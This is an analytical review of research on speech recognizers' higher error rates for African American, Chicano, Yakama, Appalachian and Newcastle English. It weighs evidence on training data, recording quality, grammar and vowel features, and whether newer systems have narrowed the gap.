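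The African American speakers in Rochester used few dialect features and had error rates close to those of white Californians. Many hours of training data from people like them might therefore do little to cover the speech in Princeville. Koenecke and colleagues warn that these 13 people may not be typical of Rochester.

### Separating sounds from words

A recognizer can fail because it handles a speaker's sounds badly or because it assigns a low probability to the speaker's words. Koenecke and colleagues tried to separate these causes, starting with vocabulary, by collecting every word that each product had output at least once. These lists contained 98% to 99% of the words spoken by each group, so missing vocabulary couldn't explain the gap.

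They then turned to word sequences. The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | preceding words))

A model that gives every word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, and lower perplexity means better prediction. The companies' language models weren't available, so the researchers used three public ones instead. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. GPT-2's perplexity, for instance, was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

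The Black speakers' words were easier for GPT-2 to predict overall, partly because they used fewer different words (5,651 compared with 6,280), but the model had more trouble with some of their grammar. In African American English, speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor". GPT-2's perplexity for that phrase was 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

For the last comparison, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 phrases of five to eight words that both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said. The two recordings of each phrase had the same words, so they could differ only in sound.

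| Product | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

On these phrases, Black speakers' average word error rate was about twice as high, 19% compared with 10% for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap as equally large, which is true of the ratio, but in percentage points it shrank from 16 to about 10. Part of the decrease is probably because the phrases were easy, since both groups' error rates were much lower.

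Phrases that both groups said probably contain little distinctive grammar. The two published examples are "and then a lot of the" and "and my mother was a".

 The test therefore shows that differences in sound are enough to produce a gap. It doesn't show that grammar adds nothing elsewhere.

### From a gap in errors to a gap in training data

Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the products' acoustic models, the parts that link sound to words, performed worse on African American English. They name "insufficient audio data from black speakers when training the models" as the "likely cause". They hadn't seen any company's training data, so they inferred this cause from the errors.

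The inference is reasonable, but the same errors could come from bad transcripts, a network too small to learn separate vowel boundaries, or fully merged vowels. The researchers also refer to speakers' race, whereas the Rochester result suggests that the amount of dialect speech matters more.

Outsiders can partly check the link between errors and training data in open recognizers, because they can find out what data these were trained on. In a master's thesis, Le (2021) ran an open recognizer called ASpIRE on CORAAL and compared its errors with its training process. Le judged that the training set had too few African American and Southern features, but did not test this explanation by retraining the model with more of that speech.

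Some of the difference in error rates could also be regional, because the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California. Koenecke and colleagues reply that errors rose with dialect density, and that Sacramento and Humboldt had similar error rates though the places are very different. The first reply is stronger, because two sites in California are weak evidence of how the products would have handled white speakers in eastern North Carolina. Scott and colleagues avoid this problem by testing four commercial systems on speakers from four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest.

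The perplexity results come from substitute language models, so they would be misleading if the companies' own models were much worse than GPT-2 at predicting African American English. Even then, the 206 phrases would still show a gap. The split between acoustic and language models is less clear in newer systems. According to Mojarad and Tang, *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Robertson, Penn and Dunbar, 2024) found that a recognizer based on wav2vec 2.0 relied more on predictable wording than an older design did, even though it had no explicit language model.

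Self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 learn about sound from recordings without transcripts. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) found, as its title indicates, that such models were not a sufficient remedy. The paper starts from the reasoning that they looked promising if the problem was acoustic.

### Tape recorders and microphones

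Identical phrases can still come from very different recordings. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, argue that recording quality distorts results from CORAAL. They call this confounding by provenance. A recording's source affects both its dialect and its sound quality, so comparing sources mixes the effects of the two.

OpenAI's Whisper was tested on seven parts of CORAAL and did considerably worse on three of them than on the other four. Interviewers had recorded two of the three, Princeville and 1960s Washington, on tape. They had recorded the third, the Lower East Side, digitally but without a separate microphone for the interviewee. In Princeville, Whisper's WER on single utterances was 56%, about twice the 25% to 27% for the two sites in Georgia.

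Li and colleagues then tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary, recorded with professional digital equipment, in which African American residents of Princeville talk about everyday topics. Whisper's word error rate was 29%, close to the Georgia figures.

This is good evidence that recording on tape reduces accuracy, though equipment probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 56% to 29%. People may speak more formally on camera, and film editors choose clips that viewers can follow. The film is on YouTube, and Whisper was trained on captioned audio from the internet, so its training data could have included the film.

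Princeville's speech also has unusual wording. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on the transcripts from each place, most of the models predicted the Princeville text much less well than text from elsewhere. Because the town has both the worst sound and the most distinctive wording, its results can't show how much each contributes.

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged the cassettes in their 2020 study and thought them unlikely to affect the main results. Their figures mostly support that view. Only the Princeville interviews were on tape. The modern Washington interviews were digital, yet their median WER was 31%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two California sites. Washington also had more dialect features and more errors than Rochester, where interviewers recorded digitally in the same year. Microphones and rooms could still have differed between the digital sites,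 so these comparisons don't fully rule out an effect of recording conditions.

Li and colleagues had no white comparison group, so their study can't show how much of the racial gap comes from equipment. Tape probably inflates the Princeville figure, and therefore the overall average of 35%, but a substantial gap would likely remain without Princeville.

### The part played by grammar

African American English has a verb form, habitual "be", for things that happen regularly. "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. Habitual "be" sounds the same as any other "be", so if recognizers get it wrong more often, unfamiliar grammar is a likely reason.

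In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) found 376 examples of habitual "be" and 2,974 of ordinary "be" in CORAAL. They tested Google's commercial recognizer and DeepSpeech, an open one, first on the utterance containing each example and then on the speaker's whole turn.

| | Ordinary "be" correct | Habitual "be" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google, single utterance | 72% | 33% |
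| Google, whole turn | 77% | 29% |
| DeepSpeech, single utterance | 39% | 8% |
| DeepSpeech, whole turn | 49% | 15% |

With more context, Google's recognizer did better on ordinary "be" and slightly worse on habitual "be", as one would expect if it used the context to replace an unlikely construction with a likelier one, such as "I'll be in my office". Words next to habitual "be" also had more errors. The difference between the two kinds of "be" remained after Martin and Tang controlled for speaking speed and background noise. Noise had no consistent effect, although a measure of background noise may not capture the muffled sound of an old tape.

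DeepSpeech's training data included Common Voice, LibriSpeech, Fisher and Switchboard. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2022 study by Martin that found that habitual "be" and similar features are rare in the last three. For this recognizer, there is direct evidence of both a shortage of habitual "be" in the training speech and a high error rate on it.

Mojarad and Tang studied the omission of "is" and "are", using 10,036 utterances from CORAAL and five open models. Utterances with a missing verb had a WER 10 to 14 percentage points higher than utterances that included it. They compared this with a pronunciation feature, dropping a final consonant, as in "tes" for "test". Dropping the consonant made recognizers more likely to get that word wrong, but it raised the utterance's WER by at most 3 points, and for four of the five models that increase disappeared in stricter analyses.

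Mojarad and Tang's results don't show that grammar matters more than pronunciation, because the study tested only one feature of pronunciation, a dropped consonant, and no vowels. They also used software to label whether a speaker had dropped the consonant. Its labels matched one human listener's on 64% of the words and another's on 41%, while the two listeners agreed on 60%. With so many doubtful labels, the measured effect of dropping the consonant is probably smaller than the real one.

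Grammatical features are also much rarer. The snippets that Koenecke's linguist coded had 47 words on average, with 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar. A gap of 16 percentage points over 47 words is

0.16 × 47 ≈ 7.5 extra errors

Grammar alone could explain the gap only if each grammatical feature caused about 15 errors. Mojarad and Tang measured a far smaller effect of 12 points, or about one error in an eight-word utterance. This calculation is rough because the coded snippets don't perfectly match the whole sample, but it suggests that grammar accounts for a minor part of the gap.

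Pronunciation doesn't easily account for it either. Each of the 3.5 pronunciation features would have to cause about two errors. Some errors probably spread to neighboring words, and others may come from vowels, rhythm or recording conditions that the linguist didn't list.

### Newer tests

The speech company AppTek has released a test that avoids several of these problems. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 156 people with 14 accents as they improvised calls between a customer and an agent. Everyone used the same online platform, mostly from home on a laptop or phone. None of the speech had been public before, so recognizers released before the test could not have trained on it. They may have trained on CORAAL, which has been public for years.

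Beck and colleagues tested 12 open models. All are free to download, and none is a paid transcription service. These are the results for the four accents closest to the subject here:

| Accent | Speakers (women, men) | Hours | Parakeet v2 | Whisper Large v3 | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General US | 14 (10, 4) | 9.3 | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Southern US | 10 (7, 3) | 9.2 | 7.8% | 12.1% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
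| African American | 10 (9, 1) | 8.5 | 9.0% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Mexican | 10 (4, 6) | 8.8 | 10.9% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 12.2% |

All 12 models made more errors on African American English than on either general or Southern US English. Their word error rates on African American English were 1.3 to 1.5 times their rates on general US English. Since all the speakers recorded in much the same way, old tapes can't explain the gap. The Southern results also suggest that regional accent explains only part of it, although the paper doesn't report where the African American speakers grew up.

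The agreement between models is less impressive than it looks because all 12 processed the same ten speakers. If individual error rates had a standard deviation of 4 points, again an assumed figure, the standard error of the 3-point gap would be

√(4²/10 + 4²/14) ≈ 1.7 points

The gap is less than twice that. The average WER for Canadian English was 9.9%, almost the same as for African American English, even though most Canadian vowels are close to general American ones. Differences of this size can evidently come from the particular speakers, topics or microphones rather than the accent.

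On the other hand, the test may understate the problem for African American English. Nine of the ten speakers were women, and in the 2020 study error rates were much higher for Black men than for Black women. Many of the speakers had experience with voice recording or call centers, and people playing a customer or an agent may use fewer dialect features than they would with friends.

Technical choices can affect error rates more than accent does. Whisper Large v3 had an average WER of 10.7% when people had cut the audio into utterances and 42.9% when software cut it every 30 seconds. The table above uses a third method, automatic detection of pauses. Beck and colleagues also wrote extra rules for standardizing the text, which lowered error rates by about 1 percentage point, a third of the gap between African American and general US English. The reduction was similar for all models and test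 sets, so it shouldn't have changed the gap much.

The drop from a 16-point gap in 2020 to a 3-point gap here is not evidence of progress, since the speakers, tasks and systems all differ. *Connecting the Dots* tracks systems over time on the same datasets, which is a better way to measure change.

Even for a single model, the size of the gap depends on the test. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports error rates by ethnicity for nine open models, six of which Beck and colleagues also tested. The table compares two of the six:

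| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio | Ratio in the AppTek test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Whisper appears to perform almost equally well across groups in one test, but less evenly than the other recognizer in the second. The first test grouped people by ethnicity and the second by accent. Still, anyone who used a single ratio to estimate a model's training coverage could reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

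Recent tests of commercial products are scarcer. *Dialect Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Gregg, Aryal and Washington, Howard University, 2026) compared products including Microsoft's Azure AI Speech on African American English and on standard English from Common Voice. It reports a t statistic of 74 for Azure's word error rate, where anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. A value that high rules out chance, but the t statistic grows with sample size and doesn't give the size of the gap. Common Voice consists mostly of read sentences, so if the African American English recordings were more conversational, speaking style could account for much of the difference.

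Another Howard team, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026), collected and transcribed more than 200 hours of African American English as questions and responses. They are using the recordings to evaluate Amazon Transcribe, Deepgram and Whisper. The collection has over 20 times as much African American English as the AppTek test, so it could give much firmer estimates, provided the hours come from many speakers and the comparison group answers similar questions.

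### Chicano and Indigenous English

Output tests seldom include Chicano English under its own name. The "Mexican" speakers in the AppTek test were native to Mexico, so the 12.2% error rate probably reflects mostly second-language English. It is weak evidence of how well recognizers transcribe people who grew up speaking English in East Los Angeles.

One exception is a 2024 study by Harris, Mgbahurike, Kumar and Yang of Georgia Tech and Stanford, which compares wav2vec 2.0, Whisper and HuBERT (another self-supervised model). It covers Chicano English and considers gender and dialect together. Mojarad and Tang cite it as evidence that such models still performed unevenly for African American English. Because all three models are open, the study is only indirect evidence about commercial products.

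Results by ethnicity are easier to find but hard to interpret. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, six of the nine models had lower error rates for Hispanic speakers than for white speakers, and six had lower rates for Native American speakers. Whisper Large v3, for example, had a word error rate of 5.6% for Hispanic speakers, 7.4% for Native American speakers and 9.4% for white speakers.

These figures don't show that the models handle Chicano or Indigenous English well. If one in ten of the Hispanic speakers used Chicano English and had a WER of 12%, while the rest had a WER of 4.9%, the group's average would be

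0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4.9% ≈ 5.6%

That matches Whisper's result, yet the Chicano English speakers would have more than twice the error rate of the others. There could be a similar gap between Yakama English speakers and the others included in the Native American average. To find out, researchers would need to label speakers by dialect and report each dialect's error rate separately.

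## Tracing transcription errors to particular vowels

A group's error rate does not show which sounds a recognizer had trouble with. To find out, phoneticians compare each incorrectly transcribed word with the speaker's pronunciation.

Researchers at the University of Washington have traced transcription errors to particular vowels in five commercial speech recognition products, using recordings from the Pacific Northwest English corpus. The full corpus has 112 native English speakers aged 20 to 93, all long-term residents of the region: 68 Caucasian American, 19 Asian American, 12 Chicanx, 8 Yakama and 5 African American.

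### Following one word

In one recording, an African American speaker says "caught" with a different vowel from the one in "cot", and a linguist transcribes it as roughly k-aw-t. The corpus's pronunciation dictionary lists two versions of "caught", one with the "aw" vowel and one with the vowel of "cot". The speaker used the "aw" version, so software tags the word as an example of keeping the vowels distinct. The software then lines up the speaker's words with the recognizer's output. Apple's recognizer produced "cut", so the study counts one error that coincides with the vowel distinction.

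An error can coincide with a feature without being caused by it. If a product mistranscribes 24% of a group's words, it will mistranscribe about 24% of the words tagged with the feature even if the feature has no effect. The error rate on tagged words suggests that the feature causes errors only if it is clearly higher than 24%.

Both Washington studies report a "phonetic error rate", but they define it differently. Wassink divides the number of coded errors (E) by the number of words (N):

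errors per 100 words = 100 × E / N

In an example from the 2021 lecture, 668 errors in 16,276 words give a rate of 4.1. Scott and colleagues instead apply the formula for word error rate to individual sounds:

sound-level error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of sounds the speaker produced. S, D and I are the numbers of sounds substituted, deleted and inserted when software compares those sounds with the dictionary pronunciation of the recognizer's output. Transcribing "caught" as "cut" gets one of three sounds wrong, an error rate of 33%, although the whole word is wrong.

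The sound-level rate can score a wrong word better than the right one when a speaker merges two vowels. Suppose someone pronounces "pen" as p-ih-n. If the recognizer writes "pin", the sounds match and the rate is zero. If it correctly writes "pen", the dictionary pronunciation is p-eh-n and the rate is 33%. Scott (2023) acknowledges this problem in *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors*, the master's thesis behind the later paper, and expects such cases to be rare. The later paper's worked example for "pen" records a wrong vowel when the output is "pin", which seems to be a mistake.

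### Microsoft's recognizer

Wassink's team ran 13 hours of speech from 16 people through CLOx, a transcription tool that sends recordings to Microsoft's speech service. The speakers talked freely, played word games (such as explaining the difference between a sack and a bag) and read a 342-word fable aloud. Coders listened to the recordings and sorted the errors into 17 classes of sounds and six general types, such as proper names and fillers.

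| Group | Speakers | Words | Errors per 100 words | Share involving vowels | Share involving named consonant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 19,142 | 1.6 | 10% | 0% |
| African American | 3 | 22,773 | 3.6 | 9% | 2% |
| Yakama | 6 | 22,695 | 6.3 | 8% | 10% |
| Chicanx | 3 | 9,174 | 6.6 | 23% | 5% |

The last two columns are sums of rounded percentages from the lecture's charts. The vowel column includes a catch-all class for vowel errors that fit no named feature.

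The Yakama and Chicanx speakers had about four times the white speakers' error rate. Vowels seem to matter most for the Chicanx group, whose errors included "peg" transcribed as "pig". In Yakama English, consonants caused slightly more of the classified errors than vowels. "Pen them" came out as "pendam", because the speaker pronounced the "th" as a d, and "diggin" came out as "dig in". The Yakama vowel errors included "medicine" transcribed as "Madison".

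One transcription error for the African American speakers was "had" in place of "head". Many speakers of African American English raise the vowel in "head", which should make it sound more like "hid". One example proves little, but a vowel error may not come from a dialect's best-known vowel feature.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of each gap comes from vowels. If the rates cover every error in the charts, African American speakers have 3.6 errors per 100 words, of which 9%, or 0.32, are vowel errors. White speakers have 1.6, of which 10%, or 0.16, are vowel errors. The difference of 0.16 is 8% of the two-point gap between the groups. The same calculation gives 7% of the gap for Yakama speakers and 27% for Chicanx speakers.

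However, Wassink's formula, as written, includes only errors in the targeted sound classes. If the rates leave out the general error types, the three figures rise to about 24%, 21% and 62%. Vowels would then explain most of the Chicanx gap, but still only a minor part of the other two.

In the lecture, Wassink estimated that handling dialect features could eliminate about 26% of errors. In the paper that followed in 2022, Wassink, Cady Gansen and Isabel Bartholomew attribute 20% of all errors to these features, of which they now count 18. The two estimates may differ because of how the researchers treated the catch-all classes. In the lecture's charts, the 15 specific features account for about 12% of errors across the groups. Adding the catch-all for vowels raises the share to 17%, and adding the one for all other sound errors, such as "grading" transcribed as "grating", raises it to 40%.

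The group differences are less certain than the word counts suggest. The lecture's statistical test uses 792 observations, but they come from only 16 people. The test found clear differences between white speakers and both Yakama and Chicanx speakers. It reported none between white and African American speakers. (The published test statistic also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, not below 0.001 as the slide has it.)

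Wassink notes that 70% of the errors occurred in conversation, but conversation also made up roughly four fifths of the words, so that figure alone doesn't show that casual speech was harder to recognize. Separate tests in the lecture found lower error rates in the reading task than in conversation for all four groups. Those results are better evidence if the rates are relative to the number of words in each task, but the slides don't make clear whether they are.

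### Four more products

In July and August 2022, Scott ran recordings from the same project through recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. Scott worked for Amazon at the time, but not on its recognizer. These are the word error rates that Scott and colleagues published:

| Group | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
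| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| Chicanx | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

Chicanx speakers had the highest average error rate only because of IBM's results. With IBM excluded, the African American, Chicanx and Yakama groups all average between 19% and 20%, compared with 12% for white speakers.

According to the paper, the recordings came from word lists read by four people in each group, two men and two women. But the thesis lists three African American, four white, four Chicanx and five Yakama speakers, who read both word lists and the fable. The published numbers seem to come from the sample described in the thesis. The thesis counts 7,719 words from African American speakers, and the paper reports 1,854 errors for them on Apple's product, an error rate of 24%. The other groups' totals also fit, and the paper's own table of dialect features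 has the same uneven speaker counts.

According to the thesis, the groups did not all read the same words. The three African American and four white speakers read one word list, while the Chicanx and Yakama speakers read another. Some of the difference between white and Yakama speakers could therefore come from the words.

The lists put each word in the phrase "write ___ today", which gives a recognizer almost no useful context. All four products made more errors on the lists than on the fable, as one would expect if context often makes up for an unclear vowel.

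### Whether vowels drive the gap

Scott and colleagues looked for eleven dialect features, five of them in vowels:

- keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct
- merging "pin" and "pen"
- pronouncing "time" as "tahm"
- merging "fool" and "full"
- merging "feel" and "fill"

The other six concern consonants. Speakers may drop the r in "car", pronounce "th" as d or t, pronounce it as f or v, shorten "test" to "tes", end "had" with a t, or drop a final t or d (sometimes replacing it with a catch in the throat).

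Scott and colleagues conclude that vowel differences cause the disproportionate errors, especially for African American speakers. They presented the paper with the same conclusion at a conference on language resources in May 2026. Earlier evidence makes a phonetic cause plausible, since commercial recognizers made more errors on Black speakers even when both groups said identical phrases. But the paper's own counts give the conclusion little support.

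The thesis looked for ten of the eleven features, but only three occurred more than twice in the whole sample. The speakers were reading carefully, and the transcribers may have missed some fine differences in sound. The table compares the number of errors that coincided with the three features, added up over the four products, with the number expected (in brackets) if the features did not cause errors. The expected number is the number of tagged words multiplied by the group's word error rate on each product.

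| Feature | African American | White | Chicanx | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cot" and "caught" distinct | 18 (11) | 9 (9) | 22 (7) | 0 (0) |
| "Pin" and "pen" merged | 12 (13) | 5 (8) | 0 (12) | 8 (13) |
| Final consonant group shortened | 6 (20) | 12 (21) | 10 (20) | 31 (24) |

The expected numbers are approximate, but they give no evidence that the "pin" and "pen" merger caused extra errors for any group. Keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct coincided with 7 more errors than expected for African American speakers and 15 more for Chicanx speakers. All of the Chicanx errors for this feature come from one person, according to Scott's appendix of tagged errors.

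These numbers are small compared with the gap between the two groups. At the white speakers' error rates, the African American speakers would have had about 1,740 fewer errors across the four products. Even if vowel features caused all 30 of their tagged vowel errors, that would explain less than 2% of the difference. On Apple's product, keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct coincided with 6 of 1,854 errors for African American speakers and 5 of 1,218 for white speakers, a slightly smaller share for the African American speakers.

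The feature didn't separate the two groups either. African American speakers used the distinct vowel in 13 of 56 possible words (23%), and white speakers used it in 16 of 59 (27%).

The individual errors raise further doubts. All the tagged "cot" and "caught" errors involve the words "caught" and "cough". In one case, Amazon, Google and IBM all wrote "talk" for "caught". In another, every product wrote "call" for "cough". "Talk" and "call" belong to the same vowel class as "caught", so the recognizers seem to have gotten the vowel right and the consonants wrong.

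The appendix lists 16 errors for the merger of the vowels in "pin" and "pen", all involving "when", "again" or "against". In 11 of the 16, the transcribed vowel isn't the one in "pin". In some of these, the recognizer transcribed "when" correctly but inserted another word before it.

Scott and colleagues checked their method by listening to 200 errors and examining images of the sound. They report that about 85% of the errors they had classified as phonetic showed the expected feature. This is better evidence that the features were tagged correctly than that they caused the errors, because a feature can be present without causing an error. It is also unclear how the 200 errors relate to the published counts, which include only 133 tagged errors for the four products.

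Their other evidence that the problem lies in the acoustic model is that the sound-level error rate was 42% to 54% lower than the word error rate. But a wrong word almost always shares some sounds with the right one, whatever caused the error. If a recognizer writes "into day" for "in today", both words are wrong even though nearly every sound is right. A language model that replaced an unlikely word with a similar-sounding one would also produce a sound-level error rate lower than the word error rate.

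In a larger comparison, on an open recognizer, vowels also played a modest role in transcription errors. Le (2021), in *Race and Regionality on the ASpIRE ASR Model*, tested the recognizer on interviews with African Americans in four places and on CallHome, a set of family phone calls used to represent standard American English. Le calculated separate error rates for words with vowels that vary by region (those of "ride", "bait", "bee", "bus", "thought" and "bot") and for words with consonants that often differ in African American English. The table shows how many percentage points higher the word error rate was in each place than on CallHome.

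| Place | All common one-syllable words | Words with the six vowels | Words with the consonants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 5.5 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Washington, DC | 15.7 | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| Atlanta | 16.8 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| Princeville | 29.3 | 27.4 | 33.1 |

The gaps in the middle column are the smallest in every row, but they should be the largest if these six vowels were the main difficulty. However, Le's list leaves out the vowels of "bit", "bet" and "bat", which many speakers of African American English raise. Le also sorted words by their standard pronunciation, so the middle column includes many words that speakers pronounced in the mainstream way.

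None of these studies rules out vowels as a major source of errors. Scott and colleagues did not tag raised short vowels, and three African American speakers reading aloud may use few of the vowels that cause errors in conversation.

### Which vowels the training speech favored

Scott and colleagues also suggest that the products were trained mostly on speech from people who pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, so a distinct "aw" vowel falls outside the range they were trained to recognize. All four products had similar problems, which the researchers take as a sign of gaps in the training speech rather than a flaw in any one design.

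The suggestion about "cot" and "caught" is testable. If most of the training speech came from people who pronounce the two words alike, a recognizer should make more errors on "caught" when the speaker uses the distinct vowel. If most of it came from people who pronounce them differently, the recognizer should often write "cot" when a speaker who merges the vowels reads "caught" from a list.

The scoring in the thesis can't detect the second pattern. The pronunciation dictionary lists a version of "caught" that sounds like "cot", so the software treats the two words as homophones and accepts either one. This matters most for the Yakama speakers, who never used the distinct vowel. Their figure in the table is zero, and it would still be zero if a product had often written "cot" for their "caught". The paper describes "caught" transcribed as "cot" as a recurring error for African American and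 Chicanx speakers, but the thesis's appendix contains no such case.

The evidence for the first pattern is weak. For African American speakers, Apple's product got 46% of the words with the distinct vowel wrong and 41% of the words in which that vowel could have occurred. Using the distinct vowel seems to have made little difference. For white speakers the figures were 31% and 17%, a larger difference in the predicted direction, but these speakers used the distinct vowel in only 16 words.

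The agreement among the four products adds little, because they all processed the same recordings of the same 16 people.

Rescoring the 2022 transcripts with "cot" counted as an error would be an easy first step. A better test would have many speakers with and without the merger read both words several times. Researchers would measure the formants and count how often each word was transcribed as the other. They would also have to allow for word frequency, because "caught" is far more common than "cot" in ordinary text, and a recognizer that can't distinguish the vowels might output "caught" for both. The test would show which vowels the recognizer could distinguish, but not how many hours of each kind of speech the company had used in training.

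### Appalachia and Newcastle

Studies of regional dialects with mostly white speakers are a useful comparison. For *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) recorded people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another standard passage. They ran the recordings through DARLA, a free academic tool, and checked which vowels it recognized.

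DARLA made more vowel errors on the Tennessee speakers, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of those errors to the Southern Vowel Shift. In this shift, the vowel of "ride" loses its glide, "bait" moves toward "bite", and the vowels of "bit" and "bet" move up and forward. In Appalachia, the glide can also disappear before sounds like t, as in "right".

This share is much larger than in the Washington studies, partly because Lai and colleagues counted only vowel errors. It may also overstate how many errors the shift caused. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* reports DARLA word error rates of 59.5% for Southern speech in the Appalachian region and 47.2% for Midland speech. If the shift had caused half of the Southern word errors, the rate without it would be about 30%, far below the Midland rate. This is only a rough check, because word errors and vowel errors are different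 measures. Still, some errors that fit the shift would probably have happened anyway. A fair estimate would subtract the share of Pennsylvania errors that fit the same pattern.

DARLA is also a poor stand-in for current products. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) describes it as built on an older statistical design. Lai has since tried a newer end-to-end system. The notice for the Linguistic Society of America's December 2026 webinar, *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, mentions a "spot-check" suggesting that the errors persist, but gives no numbers.

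The same notice describes a new analysis of interviews with the speakers. Some said they adjusted or suppressed their accent, yet most of the errors in transcribing their speech still came from shifted vowels. Lai suggests that people can change words and features they notice but have little conscious control over vowel shifts. If so, companies' recordings of customers may preserve dialect vowels even when the customers are trying to sound more standard.

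Serditova and Tang tested Rev AI, a commercial recognizer, on interviews with 83 people from the Newcastle area in northeast England. Rev AI was the most accurate of four recognizers they had tried on this dialect, with an average word error rate of 32%. Two phoneticians listened to the recordings and classified 3,005 errors. They left out errors from noise or overlapping speech, and any they couldn't confidently link to the dialect.

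Pronunciation accounted for 61% of the classified errors, vocabulary for 20% and grammar for 8%. Vowels made up about 62% of the pronunciation errors, or 37% of all classified errors. The researchers had already removed errors unrelated to dialect, so vowels must account for a smaller share of all Rev AI's errors.

Many of the substitutions match local vowels closely. Some Newcastle speakers pronounce "like" with a vowel close to the one in "lake", and Rev AI transcribed it as "lake". It transcribed "say" as "see", or made a similar error, 36 times, and "see" as "say" 17 times. One would expect this imbalance from a shifted vowel, although the paper doesn't report how often people said each word.

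Unlike the Washington studies, Serditova and Tang's study compared a commercial product's errors with measured formants. They measured 1,857 vowels from 12 speakers, in words like "face" and "goat". In mainstream British English both vowels glide, but many Newcastle speakers shorten the glide or turn it toward the center of the mouth. An older woman with long, mainstream glides had one error on these vowels. A man and a woman whose glides pointed toward the center had 15 and 12 errors, respectively.

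Serditova and Tang picked the 12 speakers for their high, medium or low error counts and compared the formant plots by eye, so the result supports a link but doesn't measure its strength. The match was also imperfect, since one woman had one error and another had five even though their backgrounds and glides were similar.

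## Whether newer systems have narrowed the gap

Recognizers have become much larger since the 2020 study of five commercial products. Many people expect this growth to close accent gaps even if nobody deliberately collects dialect speech, because a bigger and more varied training set contains more of every accent. When OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, it said that training on "such a large and diverse dataset" had made the system more robust to accents.

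### What growth alone should do

Radford and colleagues found some evidence that newer systems have narrowed the gap. They compared Whisper Large v2 with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on audiobooks. Both had a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on clean audiobooks, but on CORAAL, a corpus of African American speech, Whisper's WER was 16.2% and the older model's was 35.6%. Whisper's developers had not sought out any particular dialect of English.

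A fall in errors doesn't necessarily close a gap, though. Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper's error rates across languages and estimated that the WER halves with every 16-fold increase in training speech, which means that

WER ∝ hours^(−1/4)

If the same rule held for dialects, more training data alone could narrow the gap in percentage points without changing the ratio of the error rates. Suppose a recognizer had a WER of 10% for the majority and 20% for a minority. Multiplying all the training speech by 16, with the same mix of speakers, would cut these rates to 5% and 10%.

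The rule is only a rough guide, since much of what a model learns from other English speech can also help it recognize a dialect. The rule also failed to hold for English as a whole. Medium-sized Whisper models had an average word error rate of 30.5% on twelve English test sets after training on about 3,400 hours of audio in all languages, 10.9% after 54,000 hours and 9.9% after 681,000. Under the rule, the last increase should have lowered the rate to about 5.8%. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have been close to human accuracy, or undertrained for so much data. The first explanation is less convincing for dialects that recognizers still handle badly.

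### Sixteen systems on the same recordings

The most direct test of whether newer systems have narrowed the gap is *Connecting the Dots*, which Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues published in October 2026. They ran 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight test sets. The systems came from Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. Most are open models, but Google's Chirp 3 is a commercial product.

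The researchers started from 39 candidate datasets and rejected those that lacked accent labels, lacked native speakers for comparison or had too many noisy recordings. That left four corpora, which they divided into eight test sets. According to the paper, the developers of the 16 systems had not evaluated their models on any of these.

For each test set, the gap is the WER for the accent with the highest average error minus the WER for a standard accent, which is mainstream US English in seven sets and southern British English in the eighth. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points between Irish and southern British English to 26 points between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English in readings from *The Little Prince*.

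Metzger and colleagues then checked whether newer systems tended to have smaller gaps. The decline was statistically significant on only two of the eight datasets. On L2-Arctic, in which second-language speakers read sentences, the rank correlation between release date and gap was −0.60, but even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR83, the British and Irish set, the correlation was −0.75. The gap there mostly narrowed but widened again over the latest releases, and the newest system's gap was about 9 points, the historical average.

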